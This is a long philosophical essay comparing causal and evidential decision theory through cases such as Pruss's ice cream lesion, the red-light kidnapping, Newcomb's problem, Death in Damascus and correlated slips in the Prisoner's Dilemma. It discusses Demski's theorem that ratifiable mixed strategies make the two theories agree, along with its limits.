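In *An odd decision theory* (2025), the philosopher Alexander Pruss arrives at the same condition and accepts that it sometimes permits more than one act. He starts with a version of the smoking lesion in which a gene causes a horrible death and also makes people likely to choose ice cream flavour A over flavour B. EDT therefore recommends B, whichever flavour tastes better.

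Pruss then changes the case so that the gene also determines taste. Everyone with the gene enjoys A and dislikes B, everyone else does the reverse, and all these likes and dislikes are equally strong. You will taste only one of the flavours (Pruss suggests oyster and sea urchin), only once, and you can't tell beforehand which you would like. You have a 3/4 chance of having the gene. If a pleasant taste is worth +1 and an unpleasant one −1, CDT recommends A, because it values A at 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and B at −0.5, apart from the risk of death, which is the same for both. EDT recommends B, since choosing B is evidence that you will escape the horrible death.

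Pruss doubts that CDT is right here. If you choose A, you will conclude that you probably have the gene and will like A, so you will be glad of your choice before you have tasted anything. If you choose B, you will be glad for the corresponding reason. He therefore proposes that an option is permissible if CDT permits it when you condition the probabilities on choosing it, and required if no other option is permissible. For single acts, this is the ratifiability condition. He adds that under it you should choose the tastier flavour in his first case and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor.

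Which flavours are permissible depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose people with the gene choose A with probability 0.9 and people without it choose A with probability 0.1. Choosing B then lowers your probability of having the gene from 0.75 to 0.25, so B looks better and both flavours are permissible. But if people without the gene were less than three times as likely to choose B as people with it, you would still be more likely than not to have the gene after choosing B, and only A would be permissible.

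The diagnosis of mismatched utilities explains what is odd about Demski's robots, but it doesn't explain every conflict that arises from ignorance of oneself. In Pruss's case, the ice cream eater values pleasure whether or not she has the gene. She doesn't know which flavour will give her pleasure, but that is a fact about her body. Each possibility already has the right utility, so the corrected formula changes nothing, and CDT and EDT still disagree.

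The case also avoids the objection Demski raised against the classic smoking lesion, as long as people follow Pruss's rule. If everyone followed CDT, they would all choose A, and the choice would be no evidence of the gene. But Pruss's rule permits both flavours, so the gene could influence which one a person picks. A population that followed the rule could therefore produce the statistics the case describes.

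### Paying for more red lights

Even if nothing about the agent's tastes is hidden, EDT can recommend paying for good news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) imagine that kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will release their prisoner, John, if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First, he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that the light in any later round is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

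Suppose there are 200 such prisoners, 100 for each result of the coin. If they don't pay, the tails prisoners see 180 red lights over the two rounds and the heads prisoners see 20. A prisoner looking at a red light should therefore put his chance of torture at 180/200 = 0.9. If they do pay, 90 tails prisoners and 10 heads prisoners see red in the first round and are sure to see it again in the second. In each group, nine of the others also see red in the second round. That makes 189 red lights for the tails prisoners and 29 for the heads prisoners, so the chance of torture given a red light is 189/218, or about 0.867.

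EDT therefore tells John to pay, if a drop of three percentage points in the probability of torture is worth more than a dollar to him. But the kidnappers torture 100 of the 200 prisoners either way. Paying has only added nine red lights to each group, so that a red light means less. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts your migraines to send you some false alarms as well, so that each alarm is less worrying. (They give the two lights different brightnesses in the version that yields 0.867, which makes the result independent of disputes about how to reason when you don't know which moment you are in.)

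The tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidence comes from what John does on seeing red, and no prior feeling makes it redundant. A defender of EDT also can't answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that its followers end up richer, because payers suffer torture as often as non-payers and have less money. Isaacs and Levinstein regard this case as better evidence against EDT than Newcomb's problem, where the right answer is still in dispute, and they note that it needs no extraordinary predictor.

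They acknowledge that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice. After John learns that he has decided to pay, he can still see that paying costs a dollar and affects nothing he cares about, so only refusing is ratifiable. They are sceptical of such requirements, mainly because in some problems no act is ratifiable. Pruss admits the same about his own rule and calls it weird. (Mixed strategies, which the next section discusses, are one response.)

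John would also keep his money if he chose his policy in advance. Before he has seen any light, his chance of torture is 0.5 whether his policy is to pay or to refuse, and the policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average. An updateless EDT agent would therefore refuse, as it does in XOR blackmail. The case is strong evidence against ordinary EDT but gives no reason to prefer updateless CDT to updateless EDT.

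### Should verdicts on cases decide between theories?

Most of these arguments start with a judgement about what the agent should do and fault any theory that conflicts with it. DiGiovanni (2026) objects to this method in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. To judge that you should choose an act is to claim that there are good reasons for choosing it, so only those reasons can justify the judgement, and a strong feeling that it is correct adds nothing to them. Intuitions about cases are useful for finding possible reasons, which we should then assess on their merits. A footnote in the paper quotes Demski's introduction of the smoking robots as a public example of arguing from verdicts, because it presents the problem as one that CDT solves correctly and updateless EDT does not.

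DiGiovanni shares the common intuition that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and traces it to the principle that decisions shouldn't be about managing the news. But DiGiovanni also feels strongly that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself, because the copy will cooperate if and only if one does, and this reason sounds like managing the news too. The two verdicts can't settle which theory is correct, since the reasons behind them seem to conflict. That leaves the question of how plausible each reason is on its own.

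The quotation is a little unfair to Demski, who also explained his verdict by saying that EDT goes wrong because the robot can't condition on all the inputs to its decision. But DiGiovanni's advice suits the original and reversed cases well. If we count verdicts, each theory fails once. The reason behind the original case is that an agent shouldn't give up a benefit to avoid evidence of something it can't change. In the reversed case, it is that an agent should use whatever it learns from its choice about the effects of its acts. These reasons are compatible, and ratifiability satisfies both. Neither determines whether the smoke-lover in the reversed case should settle on smoking or abstaining, so a strong feeling that it should smoke would need some further reason.

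The feeling may be a sign of a reason that nobody has yet stated, but *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that we would need some record of such feelings turning out to be right, and that philosophers have rarely had the feedback to build one. The sword example gives another reason for caution in the robots' case, because it offers a specific explanation of how the feeling could mislead us: we know the robot's utility function and the robot does not.

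Isaacs and Levinstein share some of this suspicion. They observe that intuitions about cases differ and that any sensible theory looks best by its own measure of success, so the strongest argument against a theory is to make its measure look foolish. Their argument relies on the verdict that John obviously shouldn't pay, but it also applies a test that supporters of EDT themselves use in Newcomb's problem, which is to compare how well people who make each choice do on average. By that test, paying is the worse choice.

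## What if the hidden variable is the agent's own decision?

While an agent deliberates, it doesn't know the output of its own decision procedure, so the output is a hidden parent of its act.

EDT's advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent not yet knowing its decision. To such an agent, taking one box is evidence that its procedure leads to one-boxing, and therefore that the predictor foresaw it. EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player can pay $1 to give the other $3. An EDT agent facing an exact copy expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it values paying at $2 and not paying at $0. A CDT agent holds the copy's act fixed, so it values not paying at $1 more than paying.

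If the agent knows its decision before it scores its acts, the act may give it no further evidence. Demski proves a theorem to this effect in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*.

### The mixed-strategy theorem

The theorem uses a Bayesian network with an arrow from a decision node, D, to the act, A. The value of D is a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each available act, and A is drawn at random according to those probabilities. CDT and EDT both use this network, but only CDT interprets its arrows as causes. Demski complains that informal comparisons often give CDT a causal model and EDT a probability distribution without checking that the two are compatible.

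He makes three assumptions:

- **Exploration.** Every mixed strategy gives every act at least a small probability ε.
- **Ratifiability.** The agent knows its mixed strategy when it scores its acts, and the strategy gives more than ε only to acts with the highest score.
- **Implementability.** The act has no parent except D, so nothing else influences the random draw.

For a single act, ratifiability requires that the choice still look best once the agent knows it has made it. The ratifiability assumption extends this condition to mixed strategies. The theorem states that, under this assumption, CDT and EDT allow exactly the same mixed strategies.

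The proof uses the screening-off argument, with the decision D replacing the agent's other inputs. D is the act's only parent, and exploration keeps every act's probability above zero. Once the agent knows its strategy, its act therefore provides no further evidence about anything that isn't downstream of the act, so CDT and EDT give each act the same score. A strategy that gives probability above ε only to the best acts under one theory therefore does so under the other.

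The agent doesn't have to know why it decided as it did. Suppose that Demski's robots still can't observe their utility functions but do know their own smoking rates. In the EDT equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoked at a rate of 1.5ε and non-lovers at ε, so a smoke-lover could now infer its type from its rate. Once a smoke-lover knows its strategy, smoking is no further evidence that it is on the hunter's list, and smoking is better by 10 whatever it believes about the list. So the only ratifiable strategy for a smoke-lover, under both EDT and CDT, is to smoke as often as exploration allows.

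### Newcomb's problem three ways

Suppose the predictor inspects the agent's program the day before, works out which mixed strategy the agent will choose, and puts the million in the opaque box if that strategy favours taking one box. The exploration rate is 0.01, so the agent has two strategies to choose from, which are taking one box with probability 0.99 and taking both boxes with probability 0.99.

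The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and fails only when the agent explores. If the agent doesn't know its decision and considers the two strategies equally likely, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of the million is 0.99 if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for both. Under CDT, the probability of the million is 0.5 for either choice, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

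Suppose that the agent knows its strategy and that the predictor can't foresee the random draw. The opaque box is then certainly empty if the strategy favours both boxes, and certainly contains the million if it favours one. In either case, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000, so only the strategy that favours both is ratifiable under either theory. An agent that follows it gets $1,000 in 99 per cent of cases and nothing when it explores. The predictor is as accurate as before, but the agent no longer learns anything about the opaque box from its own act, because it already knows its strategy.

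Finally, suppose the predictor can also foresee the draw, perhaps because it has read the seed of the agent's random number generator. The seed is a second parent of the act, so implementability fails. Even when the agent knows its strategy, taking one box is proof that the million is there. EDT therefore favours taking one box again, while CDT still favours taking both.

| Situation | Theory | One box | Both boxes |
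|---|---|---|---|
| Decision unknown | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Decision unknown | EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Decision known, draw unpredictable | CDT and EDT | $0 | $1,000 |
| Decision known, draw predictable | CDT | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Decision known, draw predictable | EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

(The last three rows assume that the agent knows its strategy favours both boxes. In the final row, an EDT agent would abandon that strategy.)

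At these stakes, the remaining disagreements can arise even if the predictor rarely foresees the draw, although Demski describes them as extreme cases with perfect predictors. Suppose the predictor foresees the draw in a fraction *q* of cases and otherwise predicts the act that the strategy favours. Taking one box then raises the probability of the million by *q*, which is worth more than the extra $1,000 if *q* is above one in a thousand.

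The Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way. If two copies share a strategy but use separate random numbers, an agent that knows the strategy gains nothing from cooperating. If the strategy is to pay with probability 0.01, for example, the agent expects $0.03 from the copy whether or not the agent itself pays, so paying is worth −$0.97 and not paying is worth $0.03.

Demski doesn't think these results are good. He concludes that an introspective agent has essentially one way of evaluating what would happen if it acted differently, and that this method handles Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma badly. He would instead address those problems with tools such as bargaining, updateless reasoning and predictable exploration, in which others can foresee the agent's random draws.

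But updateless reasoning helps in Newcomb's problem only if the agent sets aside its knowledge of its own decision. An updateless EDT agent that does so is back in the first situation and takes one box. An updateless CDT agent takes one box if it chooses its policy early enough to affect the prediction, and both if it chooses after the predictor has inspected its program. EDT and CDT agree here when the agent knows its own decision, and setting that knowledge aside can make them disagree again.

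### Scoring acts or scoring strategies

A commenter objected that the theorem requires more than introspection. An introspective EDT agent could include its decision in its causal network and still consider its acts one at a time. Each act would be excellent evidence about the decision, and therefore about whatever caused the decision, so the agent would reason like an ordinary EDT agent. The commenter suspected that the theorem fixes the value of the decision node without treating it as evidence, and also doubted that an introspective agent would find its decision to be the act's only parent, since there might be noise.

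The agent in this objection knows that it has a decision node but not the node's value, so it is in the first version of Newcomb's problem above. The theorem applies only to an agent that has learned the value. But the objection does identify a choice Demski made in setting up the problem. His agents choose mixed strategies, but they score acts, given a strategy they already know.

EDT and CDT would disagree if they were applied to the strategies themselves. Under EDT, the strategy that favours one box would be worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010, and the one that favours both boxes would be worth $990. Under CDT, the prediction would count as already made, so the strategy that favours both boxes would be worth $980 more than the other. Demski concedes that scoring strategies would invalidate his conclusion. He replies that an agent that is certain of its strategy can't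 condition on having chosen the other one, because that has probability zero. He later called this reasoning "much too fast".

The reply explains why an agent that knows its decision can't score strategies by EDT, but not why an EDT agent should want to know its decision first. By EDT's own standard, the self-knowledge that the theorem assumes is bad news, because agents that find out their decision first end up with $1,000, while agents that take one box without finding out usually end up with $1,000,000.

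### Approximate self-knowledge

The theorem determines which mixed strategies are allowed but not how an agent arrives at one. If several acts tie for the highest score, the agent must happen to break the tie with exactly the probabilities it expected. A real agent might use a fixed rule, such as always taking the first act on the list, in which case there may be no strategy that satisfies all the conditions.

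Demski therefore also considers agents with a fixed rule that turns beliefs into a mixed strategy. Small changes in the beliefs must produce only small changes in the strategy, and the rule must favour the best act when it beats the others by more than a small margin. The agent knows its strategy only approximately, and gives probability zero to any strategy in which the probability of some act differs from its true value by more than a small factor. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from a suitable set to itself must map some point to itself, guarantees each theory at least one equilibrium. Demski acknowledges that the CDT and EDT equilibria could still be far apart, though he thinks one could construct rules for both theories that come close to any equilibrium of the exact theorem.

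Approximate self-knowledge limits how much an agent can learn from its own act, because nearly identical strategies give each act nearly the same probability. How accurate that self-knowledge must be for EDT and CDT to agree depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent's true probability of taking one box is 0.5, but it thinks 0.505 and 0.495 are the two possibilities and equally likely. A predictor precise enough to tell them apart puts $1 million in the opaque box only in the 0.505 case. The probability that the million is there is then 0.505 if the agent takes one box and 0.495 if it takes both. EDT values taking one box at $505,000 and taking both at $496,000, so it still disagrees with CDT. If the two possibilities are 0.5004 and 0.4996, the values are $500,400 and $500,600, and both theories favour taking both boxes.

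Another version of the argument doesn't use mixed strategies, since many agents don't choose probabilities and then draw at random. The decision node instead represents the agent's beliefs about what it will do, and those beliefs determine the act. Demski's example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between Alice and Bob, who predict each other reasonably well. If Alice expects to play rock, she worries that Bob will play paper, so she shifts to scissors. Once she expects to play scissors, she shifts again. She always takes whichever act looks best, but the incentive to be unpredictable stops her from becoming certain of her move.

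In this version, a tiny difference in Alice's beliefs can change which act she chooses, so her act may reveal a lot about which of several nearly identical belief states she is in. The theories agree only if those small differences also reveal little about what caused her beliefs, so Demski has to assume that her beliefs depend continuously on their causes. If a slight difference in belief could distinguish two very different causes, her act might still reveal which one produced her beliefs.

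### How deliberation might reveal the decision

Demski describes his proofs as versions of the tickle defence. Later writers on that defence have asked whether deliberation would give an agent what Eells called a "metatickle", the knowledge of its own beliefs and desires that screens off its act.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that notices it is leaning towards taking only the opaque box becomes more confident that the box contains the million. This may change the scores of its acts and therefore its inclination, which it can then notice again. Brian Skyrms modelled this feedback, and Huttegger explains why the results create difficulties for Eells's argument.

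Let *p* be the agent's current probability of taking both boxes. In Skyrms's model, *p* rises while taking both boxes has the higher EDT score and falls while taking one box does. The act is strong evidence about whether the million is there when the agent is undecided, but this evidence fades to nothing as *p* approaches zero or one. Taking both boxes scores higher only if the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both boxes by less than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

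Suppose the gap is 3.92*p*(1 − *p*), so it is 0.98 when *p* is 0.5. It equals 0.001 when *p* is about 0.00026 or about 0.99974. An agent that starts with *p* between these values moves towards taking one box until *p* reaches 0.00026, where the two acts have equal scores. If *p* fell any further, taking both boxes would score higher and *p* would rise again. The agent therefore remains almost certain that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts more than 99.974 per cent certain of taking both boxes becomes completely certain of it. This kind of deliberation therefore does not reliably lead EDT to CDT's advice.

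Eells replied that an agent under pressure to decide would avoid getting stuck. Huttegger thinks this changes the theory too much, because the pressure is an attitude that affects the choice without being part of the agent's utilities. He changes the other part of Skyrms's model instead, so that the gap keeps shrinking throughout deliberation, whichever act the agent currently favours. Equal scores are no reason to stop deliberating if the act is still evidence about the box, because the agent may have more to learn about itself.

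An agent in this model might begin with a probability of 0.99 that the million is there if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both, and incline strongly towards one box. As it learns about its own inclinations, the two probabilities approach each other. If they reach 0.6005 for one box and 0.6 for both, the expected value is $600,500 for one box and $601,000 for both, so the agent starts to incline towards both. Huttegger shows that deliberation then leaves the agent certain that it will take both boxes, from practically any starting point.

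The model assumes that the gap closes, so it can't show that deliberation would close it. It does show that Skyrms's point of indecision is fragile, because any further self-knowledge moves the agent away from it. Huttegger accepts that the gap may stay open if the predictor knows something about the agent's decision process that the agent can't discover by deliberating. A predictor that can foresee the random draw has this kind of advantage.

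Huttegger says that such an agent does not see itself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing based only on its beliefs, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts. A CDT agent can be in the same position: it too believes that something other than its reasons influences its choice, although it takes both boxes anyway. Lewis complains that decision theory should also serve agents with limited self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the theories, and that whether a particular agent can follow them is a separate question.

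This limits the reconciliation a good deal, because many versions of Newcomb's problem involve believing that someone else understands your choices better than you do, and Huttegger himself sees nothing irrational in that belief. He claims evidential independence only for agents that act with integrity. Frank Ramsey went further and held that an agent's present choice is, for that agent, irrelevant to anything in the past. Schwarz points out in *A dutch book against CDT?* that if deliberating agents should regard their acts this way, even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

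Demski wondered in 2017 whether advanced AI systems would face some fundamental barrier to introspection that preserved the difference between CDT and EDT. He thought they wouldn't, and cited several positive results, including work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. These results concern idealized reasoners, so they suggest that such self-knowledge is possible, but not that any particular system will have it.

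### Acts the agent never takes

CDT doesn't need exploration, since it can calculate what an act would cause even if the act has probability zero. A defender of CDT might therefore object that the theorem requires CDT agents to explore only so that EDT can work. Exploration can also be dangerous. Demski imagines red doors that might hide monsters able to destroy the universe, and an agent that tries every act will eventually open a red door.

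In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor found a way for EDT agents to do without exploration. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its expectation conditional on taking the $10 is undefined and could be anything. If that expectation happens to be low, the agent takes the $5, which makes its certainty correct. But if the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability, it sees that the $10 bill is worth $10, and this bad equilibrium disappears.

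Taylor's agents consult a conditional oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probability of one program's output given another's. The programs may also consult the oracle. Taylor considers a sequence of probability distributions over oracles in which every possible set of answers has some chance, and takes the limit as the errors vanish. She proves that a limit exists in which the oracle answers accurately even about programs that consult it. An EDT agent with this oracle always takes the $10 without exploring.

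*A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* uses this result to repair two of the theorem's assumptions. Demski replaces exploration with the requirement that expectations for zero-probability acts be limits of expectations for acts with small positive probability. He also takes Taylor's existence proof as evidence that agents can know their own strategies without contradiction.

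The limits don't guarantee sensible behaviour. Suppose one agent can end a game, giving both agents 0, or pass control to a second agent, which chooses whether both get 1/2 or 1. A comment on Taylor's post describes a stable outcome in which the second agent always chooses 1/2, because the first would be more likely to end the game in worlds where the second chose 1. This threat to end the game is irrational and has probability zero in the limit, but it still affects the second agent's choice.

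### When something else influences the act

Neither repair helps with implementability, which Demski calls the theorem's "shakiest" assumption. A problem violates this assumption whenever something besides the decision influences the act, as the predictable seed did in Newcomb's problem.

Demski argues in defence that such problems usually have the wrong causal diagram. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and, as an experimenter would, chooses its act by random draw, but with a predictable seed. It finds the million whenever it draws one box and finds the opaque box empty whenever it draws both. By the usual standards of experiment, the act controls the contents of the box. A CDT agent that learned about causes in this way would draw an arrow from its act to the prediction and take one box.

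A commenter on the post objected that two copies of a deterministic agent, far apart and with the same information, would act in perfect correlation, yet their acts can't each cause the other. Demski replied that by CDT he meant a version that uses logical causes, in which an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy. A network without loops can't contain arrows in both directions, so this version seems to require either a separate diagram for each copy, with that copy's act upstream, or a single diagram in which the choice is their shared output.

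Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, offers another argument: an agent shouldn't hold causal expectations that experience could systematically correct. His example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The opponent sees the agent's move before replying, so the agent always gets 0, but on the causal model in the example the other move would have earned 1. The CDT agent keeps choosing whichever move it least expects to choose, and its expected payoff for each move approaches 1/2 even though it never wins anything. If it could instead decline to play for a certain 1/4, it would keep playing. An EDT agent expects 0 from playing and takes the 1/4. (Demski's post names the EDT agent as the one that keeps playing, evidently by a slip.)

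Such errors can cost a CDT agent money. *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that when an agent's causal and evidential expectations for an act differ, a bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept but that together guarantee a loss. The loss is proportional to the act's probability, so it disappears for acts the agent is certain not to take. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two situations in which CDT agents voluntarily lose money, one of which involves a single choice.

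Demski recognizes that these arguments apply only to acts the agent keeps taking. If an agent never performs an act, it never gets the experience that would correct its beliefs about that act, and bets on the act's outcome are never settled. CDT and EDT agents could therefore agree about every act they continue to take and still behave differently.

### The Law of Logical Causality

Demski turned his view of causal diagrams into a rule he calls the Law of Logical Causality. If learning that an event occurred would change the probability an agent assigns to its own act, the agent must treat the event as causally downstream of the act. He intends the rule for agents that know their own decisions. If the draw in Newcomb's problem is unpredictable, such an agent learns nothing about its act from the contents of the box, so it can leave the prediction upstream. If the draw is predictable, the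 agent must place the prediction downstream, and CDT then takes one box, as EDT does.

The rule makes a clear difference in Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has predicted where he will be and will be waiting there. Suppose survival has a utility of 100 and the journey has a utility of -1. Neither act is ratifiable under ordinary CDT, because once the man knows which act he will choose, he prefers the other.

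CDT has an equilibrium again if the man can randomize. If he flees with probability *x*, Death is in Aleppo with probability *x*, since Death always predicts correctly. CDT scores staying at 100*x* and fleeing at 100(1 − *x*) − 1, which are equal when *x* is 0.495. He therefore flees nearly half the time and expects 49.5 from either act, although he always dies. Demski compares this to frantically randomizing in the hope that Death will fail. EDT scores staying at 0 and fleeing at −1, so an EDT agent stays and avoids losing 1 on the journey. Under the Law of Logical Causality, Death's location is an effect of the man's act, so CDT gives the same scores as EDT and he stays.

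(If Death could foresee the man's strategy but not the random draw, a fair coin would give him an even chance of survival, and both theories would see the same prospects in either city.)

XOR blackmail is much harder for the rule. Suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's mixed strategy but not her random draw. When the letter arrives, an agent who knows her strategy can work out whether she has termites. Paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so she refuses under either theory. But in the original problem, the predictor foresees whether she actually pays. If she chose at random whenever the letter came, she would find a sound house every time she paid and termites every time she refused. After receiving the letter, she must therefore treat whether she has termites as an effect of whether she pays, so she should pay even under CDT.

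Nobody thinks paying removes the termites. After discussing XOR blackmail, Demski added a note to *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* saying he had become much less optimistic about its general argument. The theorem's framework couldn't express XOR blackmail, which seemed to involve a real notion of causality that differs from anything an EDT agent could learn by experiment. He didn't know where that notion came from or whether to trust it. In 2018 he still thought XOR blackmail called for updateless reasoning and shouldn't count against the agreement of CDT and EDT. Before the letter arrives, learning about the termites wouldn't change the probability of any policy, so the rule leaves them upstream and an updateless agent refuses to pay.

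The troll bridge problem raises a different doubt. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy it if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent. In a probabilistic version, the agent would assign different probabilities to crossing depending on whether the axioms are consistent. A commenter pointed out that the Law of Logical Causality then seems to make their consistency an effect of the agent's action. Demski agreed and thought this caused the agent's trouble, since an agent that thinks crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent may avoid a safe bridge. He suspected that the problem lay outside the cases in which the rule is justified, but he had not yet worked out the limits of those cases.

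## What if it is an unfinished calculation or a slip in carrying out the choice?

An agent that is still deliberating hasn't finished calculating its decision, and there are usually many other calculations it hasn't finished either. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* thought these other unfinished calculations could also make EDT go wrong, and gave an example in which the agent knows its own utility function.

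### The mission

An agent can attempt a mission that is worth +100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. Not trying is worth 0. The agent initially gives success a probability of 0.5. It can do a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and changes this probability to either 0.01 or 0.99, which it considers equally likely results. The agent won't try if the result is 0.01, but it will if the result is 0.99, because trying is then worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

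CDT scores the agent's options as follows:

Calculate first: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 89 − 10 = 34.5

Try at once: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450

Don't try: 0

The CDT agent therefore calculates first. The commenter argued that an EDT agent couldn't settle on doing the same. If it always calculated, it would only try after a result of 0.99. Trying would then be evidence of a 0.99 result, so the agent would value trying immediately at 89 and skip the calculation. The commenter expected an equilibrium in which the agent usually calculates but sometimes tries without calculating. The argument doesn't depend on the cost of 10, since calculating for free would be worth 44.5, still less than 89.

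Demski replied that EDT "isn't nearly this bad". He thought many people imagined an EDT agent wagging dogs' tails to make them happy. A wagging tail is usually evidence of a happy dog, but the agent conditions on the fact that it is wagging the tail, which is no evidence of the dog's mood. Likewise, the agent on the mission conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation. When it explores, it sometimes tries without calculating and does badly. Demski concluded that in the only equilibrium, the agent calculates every time except when it explores.

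Suppose that in 10,000 missions, the agent calculates first in 9,900 and, to explore, attempts the other 100 without calculating. Half the calculations come out well, so the agent goes on to make 4,950 attempts, worth 89 on average. The 100 attempts without a calculation are worth −450 on average. The average over all 5,050 attempts is about 78, but an EDT agent would use this figure only if it couldn't tell, when deciding, whether it had done the calculation.

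The commenter conceded that the example had confused two ways of dividing the process into action and computation, but still thought it showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before CDT and EDT give different advice.

### Results that influence nothing

The commenter also pointed out that the smoking robots use their hidden utility functions to decide, while the agent on the mission can't use a result it hasn't worked out.

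This difference explains why the mission doesn't separate the two theories. Before the agent does the calculation, the result has no influence on its choice. The agent is then equally likely to try whether the calculation would give 0.01 or 0.99, so trying is not evidence of either result. After the calculation, the result does influence the choice, but by then the agent already knows the result.

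An unfinished calculation could still matter if the agent had a hunch about the result. An experienced pilot might feel bold about a mission because of details she has half noticed, and her boldness might be a fair guide to what the full calculation would show. Trying at once would then be some evidence that the mission will succeed. But with these payoffs, she would prefer trying at once to calculating only if the probability of success were above 0.94. And if she notices that she feels bold, the tickle defence applies.

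*Is EDT correct?*, a later forum question, asks for an example of an unknown logical fact that influences both the agent's decision and something that should be unrelated to it. It suggests a law of physics that affects both whether the agent chews gum and how many planets there are. The logical fact is the law's weight in the Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. The questioner thinks the tickle defence defeats this example too. Presumably the law would have to affect gum-chewing through something like a craving, which the agent could notice.

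### Prisoners who slip together

A slip in carrying out a decision does influence the act. Bas van Fraassen used slips in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which Sobel gives these payoffs:

| Prisoner's act | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

CDT recommends confessing because it is better whatever the other prisoner does. Since the two prisoners think alike, EDT recommends silence, unless they know their own minds well enough for the tickle defence to apply.

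Van Fraassen adds that either prisoner might fail to do what he has decided, and that whatever makes one slip is likely to make the other slip too. A prisoner's action is therefore evidence about the other's, even if he already knows what they have both decided. Armendt points out that no amount of knowledge about a prisoner's beliefs, desires and deliberation can remove this correlation, because the slips don't depend on those things alone.

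Neither Sobel nor Armendt gives exact rates for the slips, so these figures are invented for illustration. Suppose both prisoners slip 4 per cent of the time, exactly one slips 2 per cent of the time (1 per cent for each), and neither slips the remaining 94 per cent. Each prisoner then slips 5 per cent of the time, but when a given prisoner slips, there is an 80 per cent chance that the other does too. Each knows that they have both made the same decision and knows what that decision is.

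| Both have decided to | Theory | Confess | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | CDT | −3.80 | −9.55 |
| Confess | EDT | −3.96 | −2.80 |
| Stay silent | CDT | −0.20 | −1.45 |
| Stay silent | EDT | −3.20 | −1.09 |

If a prisoner has decided to confess, he will stay silent only if he slips. If he does slip, the other prisoner has probably slipped too, so the expected value of silence under EDT is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.80. He would therefore rather stay silent under EDT, and silence is the only decision he would be content with after making it. Under CDT, he would rather confess whatever the two prisoners have decided.

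Making slips rarer doesn't help, because the result depends on how closely they are correlated. If each prisoner slipped once in a million times but the 80 per cent figure stayed the same, silence would still score −2.80 for a prisoner who had decided to confess. If each prisoner slipped 5 per cent of the time, a decision to confess would stand under EDT only if the 80 per cent figure fell below about 67 per cent. Demski's mixed-strategy theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the decision is the act's only parent.

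Van Fraassen's case is also a problem for Jeffrey's original version of ratifiability, which supposes that the agent has made a decision and then compares the acts by EDT. In this case, that version rules out confessing and allows silence, although Jeffrey was sure that confessing was right. Jeffrey says in a later chapter, *Decision*, that ratifiability failed in certain cases.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, compares the acts causally instead, so his version selects confessing. But the agent then needs causal judgement to separate its acts from the states they can't influence. Skyrms also notes that a misleading correlation can survive deliberation whenever the agent ends up less than certain that it will perform the act it has chosen.

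### Do slips like these matter?

Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's case is plausible, but thinks it is enough that the case is possible. A prisoner who has decided to confess might have a stroke before he can, and one who has decided to stay silent might confess because someone has secretly given him a truth drug. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, since it is a new decision. But it is hard to see why such slips would happen to both prisoners or neither.

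His popcorn problem is a more natural example. If the man in the cinema has decided to stay in his seat but goes to the lobby anyway, the hidden signal has probably overridden his decision, so there is probably popcorn. If he has decided to go but doesn't, the cause is more likely to be something like a stroke, which has nothing to do with popcorn. Jeffrey's original test therefore rejects the decision to stay and accepts the decision to go, even though the man starts out nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out.

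The tickle defence assumes that slips are symmetric. With *R* for the agent's beliefs and desires and *CC* for the hidden state, Armendt writes this condition as

Pr(A & choose not-A & R & CC) = Pr(not-A & choose A & R & CC)

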